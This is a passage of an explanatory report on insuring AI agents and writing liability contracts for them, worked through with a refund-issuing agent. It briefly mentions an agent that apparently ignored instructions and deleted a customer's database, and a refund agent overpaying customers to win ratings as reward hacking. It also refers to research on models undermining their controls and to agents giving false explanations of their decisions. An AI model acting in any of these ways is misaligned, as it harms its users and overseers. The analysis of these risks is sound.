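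The premium depends heavily on the 2% estimate. If the true chance of a bad miss is 4%, the premium should be about $45,700. Five million loan records are enough to measure ordinary variation, but they may cover only one or two recessions, and a recession is probably the most likely cause of 120 defaults.

Armilla AI (2025), which arranges AI insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, announced that it had also evaluated and insured MKIII's model. It isn't clear how the two covers divide the risk. According to Armilla AI's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*, its warranty works much like aiSure. A vendor commits to a measure such as accuracy or bias, or to a business result, and the warranty pays for the remedy if the product misses it. The main difference is that Munich Re, a large insurer, puts up its own money, while Armilla relies on other companies, including Chaucer, Greenlight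 Re and Swiss Re, to back its warranty. Armilla also sells a separate liability policy for legal defense costs, settlements and third-party claims.

### What an accuracy threshold misses

Munich Re's product page, *aiSure*, describes AI insurance as suited to "high frequency, low severity events" that add up to a significant loss. A policy that pays when accuracy falls below a threshold covers such events well. Suppose a model values 1,000 homes for a mortgage lender, with a guarantee that 95% of its valuations will be within 10% of the sale price. If it misses on 80 homes and each miss costs the lender $40,000, the lender loses $3.2 million and the policy pays, because accuracy is only 92%.

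If the model instead gets 999 homes right but values a $3 million estate at $9 million, the lender could lose more than $3.2 million on a single loan, and the policy would pay nothing because accuracy is 99.9%.

A promise about each item avoids this problem. Munich Re also backs Barker, a company that values luxury goods used as collateral for loans. Barker promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, so one large mistake can trigger a payment. This works because a sale eventually shows what the item was worth, whereas no comparable event shows whether an agent gave good legal advice.

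Munich Re also advertises cover for companies that use AI, including for lost revenue and for legal claims over discrimination and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact in a model's output). Such a policy could pay for a single serious error, but under Mosaic's $15 million limit, a company that lost $40 million would still bear $25 million. aiSure therefore covers some rare losses, mainly where the parties can measure each error and the loss stays within the limit.

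### The voice agent that ElevenLabs insured

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with a standard, audits and liability cover, according to Fortune (2025). Its co-founder Rune Kvist compared AIUC to the independent bodies that crash-test cars. A company that wants AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, first works with AIUC to fix gaps in its safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that AIUC then tests the system for failures such as hallucinations, data leaks and unsafe use of software tools, and that an audit follows.

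AIUC-1 is unusually specific. To limit hallucinations, for example, it calls for filters that check answers against source material and for citations that users can see, and the system must pass an outside test. ISO 42001, the general international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations. This comparison comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents. The report discloses that Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC.

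ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in February 2026 that it was the first company with an active insurance policy tied to the AIUC-1 certificate (ElevenLabs, 2026). The policy covers voice agents that businesses use for work such as customer support and scheduling. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but it does not publish a pass rate.

Even if the agents passed every test and the tests had been a random sample of real calls, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below one in 1,945. ElevenLabs says businesses have deployed over three million of its voice agents. If each agent took one call a day, a failure rate of one in 1,945 would mean about 1,500 failures a day. The tests simulated attacks, so the rate on ordinary calls could be far lower, but nobody can calculate it from the test results.

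The announcement doesn't name the insurer or give the premium, limit or exclusions. Leung and colleagues list a $50 million limit for AIUC's liability product, but ElevenLabs may have bought a different limit. They also describe AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that sets terms and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who would normally pay the claims.

A business that uses ElevenLabs' agents can't assume it has its own cover. ElevenLabs encourages customers to get certified separately and says agents on its platform are already up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer, whose agent answers property inquiries, got certified in four weeks. According to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a newsletter article that recommends AIUC as an employer, the audit affects the price of the insurance, and AIUC repeats its technical tests at least quarterly.

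AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers are good judges of safety because they lose money when they judge badly. That argument applies most strongly to the company that pays the claims. If AIUC earns a commission on each policy and other companies pay the losses, it has a reason to certify more customers, although insurers would presumably stop working with it if there were too many claims. Car crash testing separates these roles better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which many American insurers fund jointly, rates cars but doesn't sell policies on them.

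### The insurers that are leaving

Most businesses don't have a policy that mentions AI. If a firm's chatbot gives a client bad tax advice, the firm would probably claim on its professional liability policy, which may neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Insurers had not priced that risk, and customers may not find out whether they are covered until they claim.

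Many insurers are responding to AI risk with exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia Insurance and other insurers have filed their own versions. American regulators have so far approved over 80% of such forms.

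Insurers have some reason to worry. American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% from the year before. AIUC's analysis of public data suggests that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. An error by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline a few hundred dollars. A Minnesota solar company is now suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

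Leung and colleagues, who declare no financial interest in the insurers they discuss, mapped the market in more detail. They listed 55 kinds of AI threat and 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Three people then judged from public material whether each product covered each threat. They found a public position for 461 combinations:

- 52.7% offered cover
- 27.5% were silent or unclear
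- 19.7% excluded the threat

These are shares of combinations, not of policies or dollars, so they don't contradict the estimate that over 90% of exposure is silent. They can also overstate coverage, because the researchers counted a product as covering hallucinations if the company's website said so, even though the contract might say otherwise.

| | aiSure | Armilla's liability policy | AIUC's liability policy |
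|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the price | Past predictions and outcomes | Armilla's assessment of the system | AIUC-1 tests and audit |
| Highest limit made public | 15 million through Mosaic | $25 million | $50 million |
| Threats covered, out of 55 | 12 | 30 | 44 |

At the other extreme, one of W. R. Berkley's exclusions removes 39 of the 55 threats.

Insurers don't necessarily cover the failures that happen most often. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift rarely makes the news, so public records probably understate it. It is also much easier to measure than most other AI failures, which may be why insurers prefer to cover it.

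### Bad risks and careless customers

An insurer that charges every customer the same premium attracts those with the highest expected losses, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose 80 firms use AI agents to summarize documents, with an expected loss of $1,000 a year each, and 20 use them to trade shares, with an expected loss of $21,000 each. If the insurer charges the average, $5,000, most of the document firms would rather go without insurance. Once they leave, the insurer has to raise the premium toward $21,000 to cover its expected losses.

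Insurers can limit it by charging according to risk, but two similar products may have very different safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from leading models. The results varied widely even though the models were about equally capable. A technical test might find such a difference that a questionnaire could easily miss.

Insurance can also make customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $10,000 a year from an agent's errors and could cut it to $2,000 by paying someone $6,000 to check the agent's riskier actions. Without insurance, the checks would save the firm $8,000, so it would pay for them. With full cover, it has no financial reason to do so. Even if the firm bore half of every loss, the checks would save it only $4,000, less than they cost.

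A discount could restore the incentive. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers' premiums have varied by up to about 40% depending on the findings of safety reports. If the firm's premium were $12,000, discounts of those sizes would be worth $3,000 and $4,800, still less than the checks cost. The insurer would do better to make the checks a condition of cover.

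Trout and colleagues note, however, that an insurer can refuse a claim if the customer's certificate has lapsed. A company whose agent changes every month could therefore pay its premiums and still have no cover because it missed a retest.

### Pricing an agent by what it does

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more precise way to price agents and cites the PocketOS deletion as one reason it is needed. The method prices each job from its trace, the log of the agent's actions. It scores each action on features such as how hard it is to undo and how much it could affect, then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets. Changing a live payment system would add far more to the price than deleting a test file.

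In a simulation of 25,000 jobs for four kinds of customer, a single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job. Prices based on the traces were off by an average of $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, and some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left the market, as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

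The improvement looks larger than it would be in practice. Xu and colleagues calculated the simulated losses with rules that draw on much the same information as the trace-based price, so the price's error is small partly by construction. Few companies would knowingly let an agent start a job with an expected loss of $55,000. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sample labels, but Xu and colleagues say this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

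A test on 5,000 real coding logs gave a more modest result. Given a random failed run and a random successful run, the score rated the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for deciding which jobs a person should check but too weak to predict individual losses.

The logs may be more valuable for preventing losses than for setting premiums. When Xu and colleagues modeled both uses on 1,000 real coding traces, more accurate premiums alone prevented no losses. Sending a job for review only when the expected saving exceeded the cost cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, with 18.8% of jobs reviewed. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same protection but reviewed 51.3% of jobs.

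Trout and colleagues propose a simpler formula for a year's premium:

premium = severity × probability × usage × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

For the business whose agent resolves 65,000 queries a month, the product of the first three terms is $78,000, the yearly cost of the agent's mistakes. An insurer might multiply that by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.2 for a risky industry and 1.5 for the chance that many customers have failures at the same time. The premium would then be $124,800, including a 10% margin.

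Until insurers have enough claims data, Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of failure from realistic tests and the worst-case severity from simulated attacks. The probability would be very uncertain for rare failures. The last adjustment is also hard to estimate, and 1.5 could be much too low.

### One flaw, 1,000 claims

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 19. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and one flaw causes every failure, the insurer will see no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve:

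| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Money needed to pay every claim in 99.5% of years | $1.9 million | $100 million |
| Premium per customer | $1,090 | $10,900 |

The premiums include an assumed 10% annual cost for the reserves the insurer holds above average claims, but no other expenses. Few customers would pay $10,900 to cover an average loss of $1,000.

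Finding more customers helps only when failures are independent. Xu and colleagues show this with a formula for the variance of the average loss per customer. As the number of customers grows, it approaches:

*q*(1 − *q*) × (*S* − *I*)²

Here *q* is the chance of a shared failure, *S* is each customer's expected loss if one happens, and *I* is the expected loss in an ordinary year. If *q* is 1%, *S* is $100,000 and *I* is zero, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer stays near $9,950 however many customers sign up. If failures were independent, it would be about $315 with 1,000 customers and $31 with 100,000.

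Real portfolios fall between these extremes. According to Trout and colleagues, three model developers account for over 80% of the business market. But each developer offers several models that fail in different ways, and many companies that build on those models keep a second supplier ready. Trout and colleagues believe the danger is low or manageable now but expect it to grow quickly.

For now, insurers manage the risk of a shared model flaw with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that originate in the underlying model, including hallucinations. That protects the insurer, but it could remove much of what the customer thought it was buying. A voice agent may invent a fact because of the underlying model, the instructions its owner wrote or an outdated document it consulted. To find the cause, an investigator might have to rerun the prompts on the model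 alone and inspect the agent's logs. Without those logs, the insurer and customer could argue about the cause for months.

The policy also has to specify whether repeated errors count as one claim or many. A hotel's AI agent might wrongly tell 1,000 guests they can cancel for free, costing the hotel $500 per guest. With a $10,000 deductible per claim, the insurer would pay nothing if each guest were a separate claim, but $490,000 if all of them counted as one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers and the owners of the World Trade Center disputed billions of dollars because their contracts did not settle whether the two plane strikes were one event or two.

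### Losses too large for insurers

Trout and colleagues think insurers could cover ordinary agent failures with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. This forecast calls for some caution because several of the authors work for companies that sell or arrange insurance, including AIUC, QBE, Generali and Aon. According to the report, its authors don't necessarily agree with all of it. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than about $50 billion.

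For those, they suggest several layers of protection modeled on how the US insures nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest, which would be about $6.5 billion in a $20 billion accident. For AI, the leading developers could insure one another through a jointly owned company, and the government would pay only above a high threshold.

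A public backstop could encourage recklessness, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program, which they describe as a subsidy, did so. But they argue that the government would probably have to help after a catastrophe anyway, and that promising help in advance would let it charge for the protection and demand better security in return. Their argument is strongest if developers still bear large losses before public money becomes available.

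Leung and colleagues compare six ways to handle the failure of a widely used model and expect a government backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, lack an agreed trigger that would match the losses, because a model can be offline for a day and do little harm, or stay online and give thousands of customers the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that better pricing can't remove shared risk, and that insurers would still need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support.

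All of these schemes depend on someone being liable for the harm, because a company that can leave its losses with its customers has little reason to buy insurance against them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies can profit from agents they haven't properly checked while leaving the risks to everyone else, and they call for liability rules that make the companies pay for the harm.

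## A worked contract for an agent that issues refunds

A buyer and a seller can assign liability themselves in a contract, without waiting for lawmakers to do it. The contract below is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. It covers an AI agent that handles two million refunds a year for an online marketplace. The marketplace sells everything from phone cases to used watches, and its average refund is $60. It pays the agent's vendor 20 cents per refund, or $400,000 a year.

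The parties define two failures. The first is a wrong payment, a refund that is at least $1,000 more than the marketplace's written policy allows. The target is one wrong payment per 100,000 refunds, and each costs the marketplace $5,000 on average.

A severe event is a single mistake that leads to at least $100,000 of undue refunds, whatever the size of each refund. For example, a manufacturer might recall one batch of a $90 coffee machine, and the agent might refund all 40,000 customers who bought that model, at a cost of $3.6 million. The target is one severe event per ten million refunds.

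### What a year of counts can show

At the target rate, the agent makes 20 wrong payments a year on average, but the number will vary by chance. If the mistakes are independent, it follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of *m* failures a year, the probability of exactly *k* is:

*m*ᵏ × *e*⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*!

Suppose the contract treats 30 or more wrong payments in a year as a breach. Adding up the probabilities for 30 and above gives a 2.2% chance of a breach if the agent meets its target and a 95.7% chance if its true error rate is double the target. The table compares this trigger with two others.

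| Wrong payments that count as a breach | Agent on target (20 a year) | 50% worse (30 a year) | Twice as bad (40 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 16% | 84% | 99.6% |
| 30 or more | 2.2% | 52% | 95.7% |
| 35 or more | 0.15% | 20% | 81% |

A trigger at 30 rarely penalizes an honest vendor and usually catches one that is twice as bad as it promised. It catches a vendor that is 50% worse than promised only about half the time.

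An agent that makes wrong payments at double the target rate would take nine months on average to reach the thirtieth. The parties could check every quarter instead and set the trigger at ten, but that would catch that agent only 54% of the time in any one quarter. Over four quarters, it would also give an agent on target a 12% chance of at least one false alarm.

Mistakes may also come in batches, because one misread rule can affect several orders. If every mistake produced five wrong payments, an agent on target would reach 30 wrong payments in 21% of years instead of 2.2%. To avoid this, the contract can count each batch once toward the trigger and still compensate the marketplace for every wrong payment.

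A year's count of severe events can't show whether the agent meets its target. The target allows 0.2 a year, so an agent exactly on target has an 82% chance (*e*⁻⁰·²) of a year without one. At double the rate, the chance is still 67%. A clean year is therefore almost no evidence of which rate is right, and by the rule of three it would take 15 clean years to show that the agent meets the target. One severe event doesn't prove a breach either, since the chance of at least one in a year is 18% for an agent on target and 33% for an agent with twice that rate.

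The contract therefore handles severe events differently. It limits how much the agent can pay out, makes the vendor pay for each severe event regardless of how often such events occur, and requires insurance or collateral so that the vendor can cover those payments.

### A promise that software can read

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) defines a language for writing promises about AI agents in a form that software can process. Each guarantee names the agent it covers, lists any conditions that must hold first, and compares a metric with a threshold. In the paper's example, an agent built on GPT-4o must take less than one second on average to begin its answers, measured over its last ten messages.

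The promise about wrong payments has the same structure. The condition is that the marketplace has left the payment limits on, and the comparison is that there are fewer than 30 confirmed wrong payments over twelve months. But AgentSLA's fixed list of metrics includes accuracy and not wrong refunds, and users can't yet add their own. A guarantee, as Jouneaux and Cabot describe it, also has no field for what the vendor owes after a breach.

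AgentSLA can also measure drift, by subtracting a metric's average in one period from its average in the next. That works well for response times, because an agent produces thousands of them a day. Monthly counts of wrong payments are too small for this method. An agent on target averages 1.7 wrong payments a month, but about once a year it will make four or more in a month by chance.

Software can't count wrong payments until someone has decided which ones were wrong. Most of the contract's clauses deal with that decision and its consequences.

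### What the agent can do

> The agent may send a refund only to the card that paid for the order, and never for more than the order's price. The payment system blocks the agent once its refunds reach $1 million in 24 hours, and only two named managers acting together can restart the agent. The marketplace may suspend the agent at any time, even if the vendor objects.

The right to suspend the agent is a "kill switch", one of the newer terms described in *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* by the law firm Morgan Lewis. It prevents the parties from arguing about whether to stop the agent while it is still paying out money. The clause also settles in advance what the agent has authority to pay.

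The payment system enforces the limits, so they hold even if the agent ignores its instructions, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently did. Refunds total about $330,000 on an ordinary day, which leaves room under the daily limit for the January rush. In the coffee-machine example, that limit would cut the loss from $3.6 million to less than $1 million.

Managers could undermine the clause by raising the limit in January and forgetting to lower it, so any increase should expire after a day. Fraudsters who learn the limit can stay below it.

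The vendor can avoid wrong payments by having the agent pay less often. It earns 20 cents per refund and, under the damages clause below, owes $4,000 for an average wrong payment, so it would rather hand the marketplace's staff any refund that has more than a one-in-20,000 chance of being wrong. The contract limits these handovers to 5% of cases. It also lets refused customers appeal to a person, because the count of wrong payments leaves out wrongful refusals.

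### Logs and a neutral judge

The vendor logs each of the agent's decisions, along with the records the agent consulted, its instructions and the model version. An outside company stores the logs for three years, and neither side can alter them. If the vendor fails to log a payment that turns out to be wrong, it cannot blame the marketplace for the mistake.

Suppose the agent refunds $6,000 for a watch that the shopper never sent back. The vendor might argue that the marketplace's warehouse had recorded the watch as returned, and the log would show whether it had. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a guide for companies that hire an outside firm to build and connect their agents, recommends that these companies have access to much the same records and keep it for some time after the contract ends.

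A vendor could get around the clause by logging the agent's own explanation of a decision, which can be false, instead of the records the agent consulted. A third party stores the logs because the marketplace would benefit if an unfavorable one disappeared.

> An accounting firm that both sides choose checks every refund of $1,000 or more against the refund policy in force that day. Its ruling is final, and its fee is the same whatever it decides.

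Without this clause, the vendor would count its own failures, as many sellers of customer-service agents do, or the marketplace would decide how much the vendor owed it. The written policy makes the firm's job manageable, because whether a refund exceeds the policy is mostly a question of fact.

The firm has to check all the large refunds. If only 10,000 refunds a year are for $1,000 or more, every wrong payment must be among them. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 830 hours, or $50,000 at $60 an hour. A random sample of 10,000 from the full two million would contain a wrong payment only about one time in ten.

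If the firm finds only half of the wrong payments, an agent that is twice as bad as promised will appear exactly on target. The marketplace can check how many the firm misses by adding 50 invented wrong payments to the files. If the firm finds 45 of them, it is probably catching about 90% of the real ones.

An accounting firm that hopes to win work from the vendor's other customers may be tempted to rule in the vendor's favor. A fixed term and a ban on other work for either side help reduce this temptation.

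The firm doesn't check small refunds one by one, so the marketplace bears some losses that fit neither definition. If the agent misreads a shipping rule and wrongly refunds $40 to each of 2,000 customers, the marketplace loses $80,000 and receives no compensation. A lower threshold for severe events would cover this loss, but at a higher price.

### What the vendor owes

> The vendor pays 80% of every wrong payment that the marketplace has not recovered within 60 days, and 80% of the unrecovered refunds from a severe event. If the agent makes 30 wrong payments in a contract year, the vendor must find the cause and retest the agent at its own expense, and the marketplace may end the contract without penalty.

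These are liquidated damages set by formula. They spare both sides an argument about what a mistake cost in staff time and lost goodwill. A flat $4,000 per wrong payment would be simpler, but the marketplace would make $3,000 on every $1,000 error and have a reason to look for mistakes. The formula pays less than the amount lost, so a court would have little reason to reject it as a penalty.

The marketplace bears the other 20%, which gives it some reason to ask customers for the money back. But it may not try hard, since recovering $5,000 saves it only $1,000. A dishonest employee could also arrange a wrong refund for a friend, so the contract excludes refunds in which the marketplace's staff took part.

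> The vendor owes at most $240,000 a year for wrong payments. Separately, it owes at most $800,000 for each severe event and $1.6 million for all such events in a year. It keeps $800,000 in escrow or carries insurance that pays the same amount.

Vendors usually cap their total liability at twelve months' fees, which would be $400,000 here. A single severe event could cost twice that. Mayer Brown notes that integration contracts often have "super caps" for certain kinds of loss, but that they are hard to set for agents because "neither party can model the risk well". The daily limit makes a super cap easier to set because the vendor knows roughly how much a severe event can cost, even if it doesn't know how often one will happen.

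The separate caps prevent arguments about whether a mass payout has used up the money for ordinary mistakes, but they also give each side a reason to misclassify losses. After a mass payout of $90 refunds, the vendor would like to call the refunds thousands of unrelated mistakes, each too small to count. The marketplace might try to combine unrelated mistakes into one event. The accounting firm decides whether mistakes belong to the same event by checking whether a single correction would have prevented all of them.

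Escrow protects the marketplace if the vendor runs out of money. If the vendor had 50 similar customers and one bad update caused a severe event at each, it would owe $40 million and could easily run out.

### When the model changes

> The vendor gives 14 days' notice before it changes the model, the agent's instructions or its tools. The new version takes over only after it passes the agreed test. In an emergency the vendor may change them at once, but the daily limit falls to $500,000 until the new version passes.

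Unless the contract covers model updates, the vendor could claim after an update that last year's good record still counted, and the marketplace could claim it had never agreed to the new model. Mayer Brown points out that a single successful test proves little, and suggests measuring an agent's performance statistically on a set of cases both sides have agreed on.

The marketplace already has a good test set, because the accounting firm has ruled on all 10,000 large refunds from the previous year. The new version handles those cases again and fails if it makes 30 or more wrong payments. An agent on target should make about 20, so a version on target fails 2.2% of the time and one that is twice as bad fails 95.7% of the time. These odds are the same as for a year of live counts, but the test could take a day.

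However, the customers in old cases can't respond to the new version's questions, and they don't use tricks that fraudsters have invented since. Morgan Lewis describes a "shadow mode", in which an agent works on live cases without affecting the real decisions. That would avoid outdated cases and the risk of a costly mistake, but it is slow. Four weeks would provide only about 770 large refunds, and even if the new version got all of them right, its true error rate could still be nearly double the target.

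The vendor could cheat by training the agent on the test cases, so the accounting firm should hold some back. The clause covers every change because the vendor could otherwise describe a major change as a minor one. The vendor may not control when a change happens, because the developer of the agent's underlying model can withdraw it. The vendor should therefore use a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one, and start testing the replacement well before the developer withdraws the old version.

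### What the marketplace must do

> The marketplace keeps its refund policy and order records accurate, leaves the payment limits on, and reviews the agent's total refunds every morning. It tells the vendor before changing its refund policy or the kinds of goods it sells. If the marketplace breaks one of these duties, the vendor does not owe the part of a loss that the breach caused.

This clause covers disputes like the one that followed the PocketOS deletion, when critics blamed the customer and the customer blamed its vendors. Mayer Brown suggests that whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk. The vendor chooses the model and writes the agent's instructions, while the marketplace controls its own records and the payment system.

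The morning review matters because a mistake that adds $400,000 a day to ordinary refunds would never push the total to the daily limit. If nobody looked at the totals for a week, the mistake would cost $2.8 million.

The mix of goods also affects how many wrong payments to expect. If the marketplace sold twice as many watches and had 20,000 large refunds a year, we would expect the same agent to make 40 wrong payments. The trigger should therefore rise and fall with the number of large refunds.

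A vendor could exploit this clause by listing so many duties for the marketplace that it is always in breach of one. Mayer Brown recommends requiring the vendor to report a customer's failure promptly and then investigate whether it caused the problem. The marketplace could cheat by rewriting its policy after a costly refund so that the refund looked wrong. To prevent this, the outside company that stores the logs also keeps a dated copy of each version of the policy.

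### Could outside assessors supply the evidence?

The accounting firm can judge refunds, but it can't look inside the developer that made the model, as other outsiders have recently begun to do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

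Anthropic can, however, remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A reader who trusts METR can still learn from such a report, but the losing side in a dispute over $800,000 would want to examine the evidence.

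In November, OpenAI chose the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI without payment, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

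Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These groups study different questions from those a refund contract raises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) examines whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's work is more relevant because it examines how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the job properly. A refund agent would be reward hacking if it overpaid customers to get good ratings. If Transluce found that the tests often miss such behavior, the marketplace would have reason to rely less on the vendor's test results. But that finding wouldn't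 show how many wrong payments the agent had made.

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have a similar limitation. Developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's AI safety law and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

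The law mainly covers catastrophic risk. A version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly, published before final passage, defined the safety incidents that developers must report in terms of death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers. A $1 million mass payout would not normally count as a reportable incident. The refund agent's vendor may also be too small for the law to cover, even if the developer of the underlying model is not.

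An audit could still help the marketplace in some disputes. Cooley warns developers that the findings may become evidence in lawsuits, and a finding that a developer had ignored its own safety procedures might support a claim of negligence. The law also offers a model for choosing a neutral judge, since Cooley notes that auditors must have appropriate expertise and be free of certain conflicts of interest.

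A refund contract could require the vendor to repeat the test on past refunds within two weeks if an outside assessor publishes a serious concern about the model. The accounting firm would still decide what the vendor owes.

### The price, and who should refuse it

The table prices the package for a vendor that exactly meets both targets. It assumes that every severe event costs $1 million, the most the agent can pay out in a day.

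| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Compensation for wrong payments (20 × $4,000) | $80,000 |
| Compensation for severe events (0.2 × $800,000) | $160,000 |
| Keeping $800,000 in escrow, at 10% a year | $80,000 |
| Accounting firm and retests | $60,000 |
| Total | $380,000 |

That is 19 cents per refund, which nearly doubles the vendor's fee. The marketplace would get back $240,000 a year on average, so it would pay a net $140,000 a year for the protection and the evidence.

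A marketplace that believes the targets and can easily absorb a $1 million loss should decline the contract. If it suspects that the true failure rates are more than about 1.6 times the targets, it should expect to receive more in compensation than it pays. The contract therefore makes most sense when the vendor trusts its agent more than the buyer does.

Even a doubtful buyer may find it cheaper to have its own staff check the 10,000 large refunds before the money goes out than to buy cover for wrong payments. At $30 an hour, 830 hours of checking would cost about $25,000. If the staff caught 80% of the mistakes, they would save the marketplace $80,000 a year. Customers would wait longer for large refunds, but a marketplace that can accept the delay should probably decline the cover.

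Staff can't remove the risk of a severe event so easily, because such an event may consist of thousands of small refunds. Cover for severe events alone costs $240,000, including the escrow. Under the logarithmic model of risk aversion, a marketplace with $2 million in reserves would pay at most about $197,000 for this cover, so it should decline. A marketplace with $1.2 million would pay up to about $290,000 and should accept, because a $1 million loss would take most of its reserves.

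The daily limit is worth more than the compensation. If a severe event would otherwise cost $3.6 million, the limit saves the marketplace $520,000 a year on average, before counting the cost of delayed refunds on busy days. It requires no promise from the vendor, and the marketplace should adopt it even if it declines everything else.

The vendor may also refuse, because it can't be sure how often severe events will happen. If they happen once per million refunds instead of once per ten million, the compensation it should expect to pay for them rises from $160,000 a year to about $1.2 million, even with the annual cap. A first year with no severe events wouldn't rule out the higher rate, since an agent with that rate would still have a 14% chance of such a year.

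If the parties can't agree on the rate, they can lower the daily limit. A limit of $500,000 would halve both the largest loss and the vendor's payment for each severe event. The usual $330,000 a day in refunds would still go through, but on the busiest days in January some customers would have to wait for a manager to restart the agent.
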